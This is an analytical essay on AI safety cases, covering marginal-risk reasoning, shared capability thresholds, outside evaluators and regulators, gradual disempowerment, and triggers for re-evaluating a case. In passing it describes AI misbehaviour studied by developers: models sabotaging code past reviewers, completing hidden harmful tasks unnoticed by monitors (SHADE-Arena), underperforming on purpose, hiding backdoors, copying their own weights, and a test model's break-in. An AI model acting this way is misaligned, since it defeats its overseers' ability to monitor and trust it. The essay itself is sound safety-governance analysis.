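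The argument for such clauses is that safeguards have downsides. They block legitimate biologists and security engineers along with attackers, and blocking an attacker achieves little if he can get the same help elsewhere. A company that holds back alone may also lose customers and researchers to a less careful one. Anthropic applies a version of this argument to its business as a whole, believing that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweigh the downsides because doing so keeps the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safer practices practical. A company under enough pressure might also be more likely to abandon a policy altogether if it allows no exceptions.

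The argument against them is that one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies have safeguards that stop 95% of misuse attempts. A fourth releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60%. The first three then lower theirs to 65%, and each can truthfully say that it is still more protective than the fourth. With 1,200 attempts a year, the number that get help would be:

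| How attackers choose a model | Before the three lower their safeguards | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them use the least protected one | 480 | 480 |
| They are spread evenly and never switch | 165 | 435 |

The clause does no harm if every attacker finds the weakest model, but if attackers stay with the models they already use, the number who get help rises to more than two and a half times what it was. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is therefore the one that matters, and it depends on how many attackers switch models, which no developer has measured well. The little evidence available suggests that not all of them do. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic described in September 2026 used Claude throughout its operations, although open-weight models with no filters were available.

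Under the third condition, however, the other three companies would have to raise their safeguards again if the fourth later improved its own to 95%, because at 65% they would no longer be more protective.

Marginal-risk reasoning has a deeper problem when every company uses it. Suppose all four companies' safeguards now stop only 60% of attempts, and attackers can switch freely between companies. Each company can correctly report in its safety case that its marginal risk is zero, because its attackers would otherwise use the other three. Adding the four results together gives a total risk of zero, even though 480 attempts a year get help.

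Anthropic's other estimate partly deals with this. It covers a hypothetical industry of developers like Anthropic, so the company can't use a rival's carelessness as an excuse. But assessing the real industry requires someone to look at all the developers together, and a single company has neither the information nor the authority to do that.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

If all the leading developers accepted the same limits, a rival's release would be less of a reason to lower safeguards. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would cap how capable AI becomes relative to people, and would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

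OpenAI has reason to want its rivals to accept limits too. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal follows other calls from inside the company. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) asked for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. Lehane wants mandatory national requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

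To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next word a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gave the right word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

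Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and doesn't depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. To compare companies, though, someone would have to score every model on the same text, divided into units in the same way, and make sure none had trained on it. The larger problem is that perplexity describes only the model and nothing around it. A threshold based on perplexity alone would treat two companies' models with identical scores the same, even if one answered questions in a chat window and the other ran for weeks with tools and memory on a company's servers.

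The rest of the proposal does consider the model's surroundings. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that a score can show when a model needs closer scrutiny, but reviewers also need a way to decide whether people can monitor it well enough for development to continue.

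Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

That criticism is a little harsh on a document that presents itself as a starting point, but it is currently correct. A safety case written today can't rely on shared thresholds, because none exist. If developers agree on some, their safety cases will also have to assume that the other companies keep to the agreement. Each company would then need a way to find out when another had secretly crossed a threshold.

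### Who checks the developers

Safety cases rely on outside institutions. A developer may cite an independent evaluation, expect a regulator to step in if things go wrong, or count on courts and health services to limit the damage. Each of these institutions has to be independent of the developer, competent, and able to act.

Evaluators are the institutions developers cite most often. METR's work on the February Risk Report is an example of a good arrangement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic provided all of this voluntarily.

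Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals from June, that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the evaluator that asks the least of them. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random.

AI already does some of the checking. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had a Claude model write a review of the August report, which took 24 minutes. The review opened by stating the obvious conflict of interest, then found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for removing an entire incident that it considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

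The Claude model's review was better than a sceptic might have expected, but it can't count as an independent check, because the model probably shares the blind spots of the models it reviews. If outside evaluators also come to use Claude for most of their reading, their reviews will be less independent than they appear.

In principle, public bodies have authority that private evaluators lack. AISI is probably the most technically capable of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. However, it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. If a developer had promised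 an AISI test in its safety case and released a model during those days, the promise would have failed for reasons unrelated to the developer or AISI.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Several match things that a safety case might take for granted:

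| Gap the committee found | What a safety case might assume |
| --- | --- |
| No statutory power to get access to models | A public body tested the model before release |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Somebody without a stake in the answer checked the argument |
| No mandatory incident reporting | The developer knows how similar models have failed elsewhere |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A government could stop the model if the developer didn't |
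| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Staff who see a problem will report it |

(The right-hand column is an inference, not part of the committee's findings.)

The committee adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. New laws would only partly fix this, since most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction.

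The United States has more power over these companies but has been less open about how it uses it. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

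These events show that the US government can stop a release, which the British government can't do. But a reviewer can't rely much on a government test without knowing what the testers looked for or what would have counted as failing. The government might have approved a model because it was safe, or because the testers ran out of time.

California has taken a more public approach with its 2025 law SB 53. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead author, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and it gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

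So far, oversight relies more on trust than on verification. Ziosi and her co-authors write that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. They defend the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws, which seems fair.

The later jobs of the study's contributors also suggest how few people there are to do this work. Since contributing, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has moved to California's emergency services office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Regulators and developers are hiring from the same small group, and developers can usually pay more. These moves don't show any bias in the study.

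General regulators and courts have a harder job because they must first find out that an AI system was involved. Britain has many regulators for different AI harms, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that no single body coordinates them and that this leaves some people without redress. It also objects that developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, since those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. In finance, the Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that regulators were not "doing enough" about AI, according to *AI in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm HFW.

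Emergency services matter to any safety case that measures harm in deaths. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows sixteenfold in 20 days, so a three-week delay in the response could turn 100 deaths into more than 1,000 with no change in the AI model. Anthropic points out that disease surveillance, stockpiles and the capacity to respond take years to build and that nobody can create them during a crisis. A developer should therefore base its estimate of harm on what a country's health service can do now.

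### Institutions that stop needing people

In all of these examples, an institution fails because it is too slow, too weak or badly informed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of failure, in which institutions work efficiently but gradually stop serving people. This can happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that seeks power.

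The argument starts with why institutions serve people at all. People have some direct means of control, such as voting, suing and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that mistreats its citizens badly faces strikes, unpaid taxes and an army that won't follow orders.

AI could remove that second source of influence. If AI systems do most of the work, a company can manage without employees, and a government can raise most of its revenue from a few companies that own data centres. The government can also police a protest without asking any police officer to take part. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each organisation replaces people when AI is cheaper or better, and an organisation that refuses falls behind.

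Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread between the economy, culture and the state. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for rules that suit them, and AI systems that produce most news and entertainment can make the change seem normal. Elections and other direct means of control might formally remain but have less and less effect on what happens.

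They compare this with countries that live on oil. A government funded by oil doesn't depend much on taxpayers, and such governments have often been less accountable to their citizens. The comparison supports the argument only up to a point. Norway found oil after it had become a stable democracy, and it has remained one, so perhaps strong institutions can survive citizens' loss of economic leverage if they exist beforehand. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and serve in its army, so its example doesn't test the full version of the argument.

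Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts in a reply on the forum LessWrong that this kind of failure is plausible if developers can easily make each AI system do what its user intends. In his view, people with loyal and very capable AI advisers should be able to see that they are losing influence and ask those advisers how to prevent it. He worries more that a small group of people will deliberately use AI to seize power.

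The objection is strong against any version in which people fail to notice, but weaker where they notice and acting would put them at too great a disadvantage. A company whose AI adviser warns against replacing the staff may replace them anyway, because its competitors have. Loyal AI also serves whoever controls it. A finance ministry's model will help the ministry, and a citizen's cheaper model may do little to counter it.

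Another reply is that rights don't depend on being useful. Pensioners do little paid work and still have a lot of political power in most democracies. But they live among workers who expect to grow old, in states that still need those workers. Nobody knows whether voting rights would be as secure if the state needed hardly anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give a mechanism and some historical parallels but don't estimate how likely the outcome is, so their scenario shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

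The scenario is still useful for testing a safety case, because a model's developer could have done everything right. Most of the usual claims would still be true:

| Safety claim | Still true? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can't help a novice make a biological weapon | Yes | Its abilities haven't changed |
| Safeguards stop most misuse | Yes | The model still refuses, and the filters still work |
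| The model has no hidden goals | Yes | It does what its users ask |
| The model adds little marginal risk | Yes | Another company's model would do the same work |
| No single event kills 1,000 people | Yes | There is no event |
| An independent evaluator agrees that the model is safe | Probably | The evaluator asks about the same claims |
| Somebody would stop a model that misbehaved | Doubtful | People keep the authority to intervene but may lack the knowledge |
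| No major government relies heavily on a language model | No | Nearly all of them do |

Anthropic's February condition about governments is the only item in the table that clearly fails, and it fails early enough that officials could still change course. Anthropic wrote it to detect models that mislead ministers, but it would also fail if ministers had come to depend on honest models.

A developer could answer that its safety case covers catastrophes its model might cause, not the future of democracy. That is a reasonable limit on what one company should have to prove. But if the developer leaves the condition of governments and regulators out of its case, it can't also cite a cautious government or an alert regulator as a reason its model is safe.

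## How to keep a safety case valid as the world changes

An assumption in a safety case can become false over time. A developer might state that its staff check what its agents produce, but a year later most of the staff may have stopped checking. Someone has to watch for such changes and know how to respond.

A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, written in advance, that requires the developer to reassess the safety case. A usable trigger specifies the fact the argument depends on, a measurable proxy for that fact, a threshold, who monitors the proxy, and what they must do when it crosses the threshold. Developers tend to leave out the last two, and then nobody is responsible for noticing the change or acting on it.

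### Writing a trigger

The threshold should come from the argument. Take a software company whose reviewers catch 30% of the serious faults in its agents' code. Its safety case claims that a saboteur who needs five separate faults would more likely than not get caught. If reviewers catch each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, the claim needs

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≥ 0.5

which means that *p* has to be at least 13%.

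A threshold of 13% would be too low, though, because the claim would already be failing when the company began to respond. If the catch rate has been falling by two percentage points a month and a reassessment takes three months, the company needs to start reassessing when the rate reaches 19%. A threshold of 20% leaves a little room for error.

The table gives one full entry for each kind of assumption. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to derive its own.

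| Kind | Fact the argument needs | Measurement | Threshold | Who watches | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Staff would probably catch a saboteur | Share of changes that staff read, times share of planted faults they recognize, every month | Below 20% | A security team that doesn't write the code | Agents lose permission to merge code the same day, and the company reassesses the case within 30 days |
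| Tools | Public scaffolds don't bring the model near the danger limit | Score on the original tests with the best public scaffold and ten times the computation, every month | Half the gap between the first score and the limit has closed | The evaluation team, with an outside evaluator repeating some of the tests | The developer adds safeguards within two weeks or withdraws the model |
| Attackers | Getting past the safeguards takes 30 weeks | Time a red team needs with the best agents that attackers can get, every two months | Below 20 weeks | An outside red team | Only vetted accounts keep access to the subject while the developer recalculates the risk |
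| Other AI agents | Agents rarely pass instructions to one another | Share of running agents that a harmless planted message reaches in a day | Above 5% | The team that runs the computer cluster | The team closes the shared channel and tests the agents again as a group |
| Institutions | Health authorities respond to an outbreak within three weeks | Days from first case to public response in the latest outbreak or exercise | More than 28 | An outside public health adviser, every quarter | The developer tightens its biology safeguards and issues a new harm estimate within 30 days |

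Developers don't control what the last entry describes, but they can still act on it. If health authorities have become slower, a developer's old estimate of deaths is too low.

There is no good way to measure some facts, such as how many people try to make a biological weapon each year. Setting an expiry date on the developer's estimate is more honest than tracking a poor substitute, such as the number of banned accounts. The developer states how long it is willing to rely on the estimate and has to justify the estimate again after that.

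Too many triggers, on the other hand, cause frequent false alarms. Suppose a developer watches 20 measurements, and ordinary fluctuation pushes each of them over its threshold in 5% of months. The developer will get at least one false alarm in 64% of months, and staff will learn to ignore them. If the developer acts only when a measurement stays over its threshold for two months running, and the fluctuations are independent, the false alarm rate falls to about 5% of months. But the developer will also respond a month later to every real change. That delay is reasonable for a slow decline in code review but too long for a public jailbreak.

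### Anthropic's thirteen conditions

The closest thing to a published list of triggers is a table in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. It comes at the end of the argument about sabotage and pairs each load-bearing claim with a circumstance that would call the report into doubt. The condition about governments is one of 13 rows, which can be sorted by what each claim is about:

| Subject of the claim | Rows | Examples of what would undermine it |
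| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | 5 | An audit finds serious new signs of dangerous goals, or a new model uses at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning |
| The company's methods and practices | 7 | A test model with dangerous goals gets past every audit method, or a model hides a lasting backdoor in Anthropic's own code |
| The outside world | 1 | A major government relies heavily on a language model |

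Sorting the rows is a matter of judgement. The row that requires 25 technical staff to have some view of the model's behaviour counts here as company practice, but it could also apply at a customer's site. The row on gradual progress counts as a claim about the model because its example refers to Anthropic's own releases, although it sounds like a claim about the industry.

As a tool, the table is better than anything comparable from other developers. Five of its rows contain a number. Under one of these, a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena would clearly be reason for concern. In that test, a model tries to complete a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. Another row lists a warning sign that few people would think of. If a model's measured ability at risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning and then slowly declines for no clear reason, the model may have started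 to underperform on purpose.

But the rows don't specify who watches for these circumstances or how quickly they must act. Anthropic also doesn't promise to pause anything. A circumstance undermines the claim only "in the absence of further investigation and evidence", so the company can respond to any of them by investigating. That is sensible for an ambiguous test score, but less so if the company discovers that a model can copy its own weights to outside computers, because an investigation might take weeks and the model would presumably stay in use.

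The table focuses on the model rather than the world around it because its purpose, according to Anthropic, is to set criteria for applying the argument to future models. Nearly every new model meets the first condition, since Anthropic exempts only small adjustments that use less than 5% of the earlier model's fine-tuning compute. One remedy Anthropic suggests is to repeat part of the audit, which is a good way to find out whether an earlier argument covers a new model.

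It works less well when the model stays the same and the world changes. Suppose Anthropic had frozen Claude Opus 4.6 and all its own practices in February while everyone else reorganized their work around agents. Only the row on governments would apply directly to that change. Other rows might apply later, if the new surroundings led the model to do something alarming enough for Anthropic to notice.

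Anthropic considers use inside frontier developers the largest source of this risk, so its own practices deserve most of the table's rows. But two of its eight pathways to catastrophe involve other organisations, and the table has no row about how carefully rival laboratories supervise Claude.

The August report no longer includes the table. Its "Looking forward" section is about one page long, down from about three in February, when it contained the table. A separate section on limitations has four entries, all about the models or the tests. One is that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which is close to February's row on gradual progress but omits the fivefold threshold. Readers can use a list of limitations to see where the argument might be wrong, but not to tell when it has stopped applying.

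### Indicators from driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars face a more manageable version of this problem. A car's software may stay the same while new kinds of scooters, signs and construction sites appear on the roads. Engineers therefore attach measurements to individual claims in the safety case and keep collecting them while the cars drive.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls these safety performance indicators. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains how they differ from ordinary performance measures. Each indicator belongs to a particular claim and has a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim has been violated. A slower average journey would be a performance problem, whereas missing half the traffic cones in view would violate a claim that the car detects them.

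Some indicators are lagging, such as the number of crashes, and others are leading, such as how often a car's vision system identifies objects with low confidence. Carmakers can use both because minor crashes are common enough to count. An AI developer worried about catastrophes has to rely almost entirely on leading indicators, because the first event a lagging indicator records might be a catastrophe.

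A dynamic safety case is revised by its owner as data comes in from operation. Herd and Heinemann credit the idea to Denney, Pai and Habli, who presented it in 2015. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, adapted it to frontier AI. The paper proposed a management system that combines safety performance indicators with checkable safety arguments, which software can compare with the current state of the AI system. When the two no longer match, the software flags the affected claims for people to revise. Cârlan and colleagues tried the approach on a safety case template for cyberattacks. They cautioned that a correct initial argument still matters most, especially for severe risks.

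*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It offers reusable patterns for common problems, including one for systems that keep changing after release. It also outlines three tools: a builder that would update the safety case after each round of testing, a validator that would let a government body check it, and a registry that would store approved versions so auditors could see what had changed.

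Many organisations build their products on a model that another company maintains and can update without telling them. A hospital could test its system thoroughly, change nothing, and still have a safety case that describes a model the supplier has since replaced. The hospital therefore needs a process that reviews the safety case whenever the supplier updates the model, preferably backed by a contract that requires advance notice.

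Lee and colleagues describe their categories of claims, arguments and evidence as overlapping ways to look at a case, not a strict classification, so two teams could fill in the same template quite differently. Their practical example is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, which is very different from a model that might help with biological weapons.

### One update in numbers

Herd and Heinemann show how a measurement could change the confidence in a claim. They use subjective logic, which divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* good observations and *s* bad ones, these are

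belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. In their example, a detector found 2,334 traffic cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%, a disbelief of 4.3% and an uncertainty of less than 0.1%. They then raised the uncertainty by hand, because the formula doesn't account for whether the test images resembled real roads.

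The same method could apply to the claim that staff properly review the code that agents write. Suppose a company checks 98 changes before release and finds that staff reviewed 90 of them properly. Some months later it checks 18 more and finds that staff reviewed only 12 properly. On its own, the second sample gives a belief of 60%, a disbelief of 30% and an uncertainty of 10%.

To make the update, the company first adds the samples together, which gives 102 good observations and 14 bad ones. It then applies a penalty for the violations. A simple version of the penalty moves 30% of the remaining belief to disbelief, matching the disbelief in the new sample.

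| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| After adding the second sample | 86.4% | 11.9% | 1.7% |
| After the penalty | 60.5% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| After a third sample of 18 with no failures | 65.7% | 32.8% | 1.5% |

Adding the samples without the penalty would have lowered the belief by less than four points, because the 98 old observations outweigh the 18 new ones. That drop is too small if the old observations describe a company that has since changed how it works. With the penalty, the belief falls far enough for somebody to react, and it recovers slowly, needing 20 clean samples in a row to get back above 90%.

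Herd and Heinemann chose this behaviour deliberately, preferring a quick response to a violation over an exact probability. So the 60.5% shouldn't be read as the chance that the claim is true. (The method is also a little loose about what belief means, since it treats the share of changes that staff reviewed as if it were confidence in the claim.)

The paper lists several limits of its method. The method needs accurate data and well-chosen thresholds, which may take a lot of tuning, and constant monitoring could be expensive. It also treats successive samples as independent, although one bad week often follows another. The paper suggests raising the uncertainty over time for evidence that goes stale, but leaves the details to later work.

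Another limit is that the detector was tested in a simulator, where the true number of cones was known. A developer doesn't know how many saboteurs or attackers it has missed, and can get comparable data only by planting its own faults or paying people to attack.

Reviewers already make such updates informally. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks count as good observations only if somebody would have noticed an incident. An early version of the same model carried out the break-in during a test in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

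The indicators also need checking. Herd and Heinemann describe work by Ratiu and colleagues, who add a second layer of monitors to look for signs that the first is inadequate. For an AI developer, the clearest such sign would be an incident that no indicator had flagged in advance. If society reorganized around AI, indicators would be easier to collect because more activity would leave records that software could monitor. But models would probably do most of the monitoring, so the second layer would have to test whether those models still detect what they should.

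### What developers have promised to do

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 come closest to attaching consequences to a failed assumption. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argues that structured safety documentation should be required before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

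The procedure is fairly demanding, according to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

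Under one guideline, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. Another requires the company to have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if a problem such as a newly found security flaw might invalidate the safety case.

OpenAI had already done something like this in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face and signs that its Astra models might have critical cyber abilities. OpenAI raised the security requirements for work on those models and reported that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs would stay paused until staff had moved them to safer environments, starting with work on safety and alignment. It acted when its view of the models changed, without waiting for the next scheduled report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework,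 most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

The legal duties are about documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's law and the EU's AI Act. It mainly covers released models, plus some internal use where a model might get around oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will reassess at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if new integrations increase the risk. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a material change in how people use a model, or in the systems they build it into, is also grounds for an update.

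| What starts the reassessment | Source | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An alert that nobody acknowledges in time | OpenAI's training guidelines | Pauses the run automatically |
| A new problem that might invalidate the case | OpenAI's training guidelines | Pauses the affected runs under a prepared plan |
| Six months have passed | OpenAI's commitment under EU rules | Decides whether the report needs an update |
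| New abilities, or integrations that raise the risk | OpenAI's commitment under EU rules | Revises the report |
| Three to six months have passed | Anthropic's policy | Publishes a new Risk Report |

The triggers with the strongest consequences all concern training inside the company, while those that concern the outside world lead to a revised report. It would be better if outside changes could also trigger stronger measures. For example, a dangerous new integration could lead the developer to restrict access while it rewrites the report.

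The duty to act on changed use is broader than anything in Anthropic's February table, and it could cover most of what happens in a society reorganized around AI. But like Anthropic's conditions about code review and governments, it is hard to apply to gradual change. The developer needs to compare current use with use at the time of the original safety case, not just with last month's.

A developer may also miss a new integration, because it sees only those it builds itself and some of its customers'. It may never hear, for example, that a laboratory supplier has connected an old model to its equipment. These triggers also don't cover every change. If attackers get better free tools, the argument that the safeguards take too long to evade may become false, even though the model has no new abilities or integrations.

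### Whether frequent reports are enough

A developer could reply that none of this is necessary if it writes a new safety case often enough. A case that lasts three months only has to assume that the world will stay roughly the same for that long. Anthropic comes fairly close to this, with a Risk Report every three to six months and an update on Mythos Preview in between.

Frequent reports are valuable because they limit how far a slow trend can go before someone has a chance to notice it, and because they don't require anyone to predict which assumption will fail. Anthropic found the gap in its biological filters without a trigger designed for that purpose, though only after the February report had missed it.

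The interval between reports understates how old the evidence gets. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, but it covered events only up to 15 July. Jurkovic and colleagues published their outside review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 97 days after that cutoff, and METR published its review of the section on AI research on 5 November, 113 days after it. The 2025 pilot report also lagged behind its evidence. It described the risk as of early summer, relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August, and came out about ten weeks after that date.

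If a developer publishes a report every six months, using evidence collected up to a month before publication, a change that happens on a random day takes four months on average to appear in a report, and seven at most. With reports every three months, the average falls to two and a half months and the maximum to four. The developer may well respond sooner, as OpenAI did in August, but a regulator or customer who relies on the published case won't know it is out of date.

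Progress has also sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a safety case that allowed for one year's expected progress, as the example by Buhl and colleagues does, would cover only about six months. A developer would have to publish twice as often to keep each report as current as before.

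One row of Anthropic's February table shows how quickly this becomes awkward. The company would doubt its argument if a new model's reasoning improved by as much as the whole field had managed in three months of early 2025. If reasoning improves at the doubled pace, that takes about six weeks. The condition could then be met twice within the shortest interval between two reports. (METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which isn't quite the same thing as reasoning.)

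DeepMind's approach has a similar weakness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the company sets alert thresholds below the level of real concern. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next round of testing will stay under the level of concern. The distance between the two levels is based on a forecast of how fast models improve. If models improve twice as fast as forecast, DeepMind has to widen that distance or test twice as often.

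The reports themselves can misjudge the pace. According to the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, Anthropic showed in August that growth in its models' abilities was accelerating, but judged that it hadn't reached the company's threshold of twice the rate of progress without AI. METR found in November that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed that threshold. A reader who relied on the published judgement could therefore have been wrong for nearly three months, and only an unusually well-informed reviewer could say so. Old tests make such mistakes more likely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

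A more basic objection is that a new edition helps only if someone re-examines the assumptions behind the last one. The fastest way to write a report every three months is to update the test scores in the previous one, and then an assumption that nobody wrote down the first time will go unexamined in every edition. The Nimrod's safety case would have been no better if BAE Systems had reissued it four times a year. A developer that relies on frequent reports should at least repeat the search for assumptions each time, and include some people who haven't worked on an earlier edition.

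When developers reissue a safety case, they can also change the standard along with the evidence. By August, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. It disclosed both changes at the front of the report, but readers also need to see the new models judged by the old thresholds to know whether the risk has grown.

A safety case's validity period should depend on the assumption that could fail soonest. If a rival's model might appear within two months and the developer needs one month to respond, the case stays valid for about a month, though it could last longer if someone is watching for that release. Triggers deal with the changes a developer has thought of, and an expiry date limits the damage from the rest.

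### Cases written in a hurry

All of these methods assume that developers want to know when their safety case has failed. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) discusses proposals to let AI progress continue only as fast as developers can convince outside auditors that each model is safe. He doubts that these safety cases will be worth maintaining.

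Westover argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling safety case, even in theory, for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors will therefore have to rely on judgements that experts dispute, while developers are under heavy pressure to continue. He expects auditors to approve work that remains dangerous. He compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

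Government scientists at AISI make a milder version of the complaint in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). They write that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while developers are still building their models. AISI wants to help establish better practices but isn't trying to impose requirements.

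OpenAI's guidelines partly address the point about the cliff, because they apply to training as well as release. The 20% threshold in the code review example is also an attempt to act early, but it depends on a guess about how fast the catch rate will fall. If the rate began to fall by four points a month, the company would have less than two months before the claim failed, but its reassessment takes three months.

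The argument about pressure is harder to answer. A good trigger is easier to judge than a whole safety case. Auditors may disagree for months about whether a model has hidden goals, but they can quickly agree on whether staff read 50% of code changes or 5%. That helps only if the developer doesn't move the threshold. A developer that has spent a year on a model will find reasons why a 20% threshold was too cautious, and some of those reasons may be right.

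Developers could make this more difficult by publishing their thresholds before they know the results, and by giving the measurements directly to an outside body. OpenAI's rule on ignored alerts is also useful because training stops if nobody does anything. An expiry date could work the same way, ending broad access to the model unless the developer has renewed the case. A company in a hurry could still extend the date, but it would have to do so openly and give a reason that others could examine.
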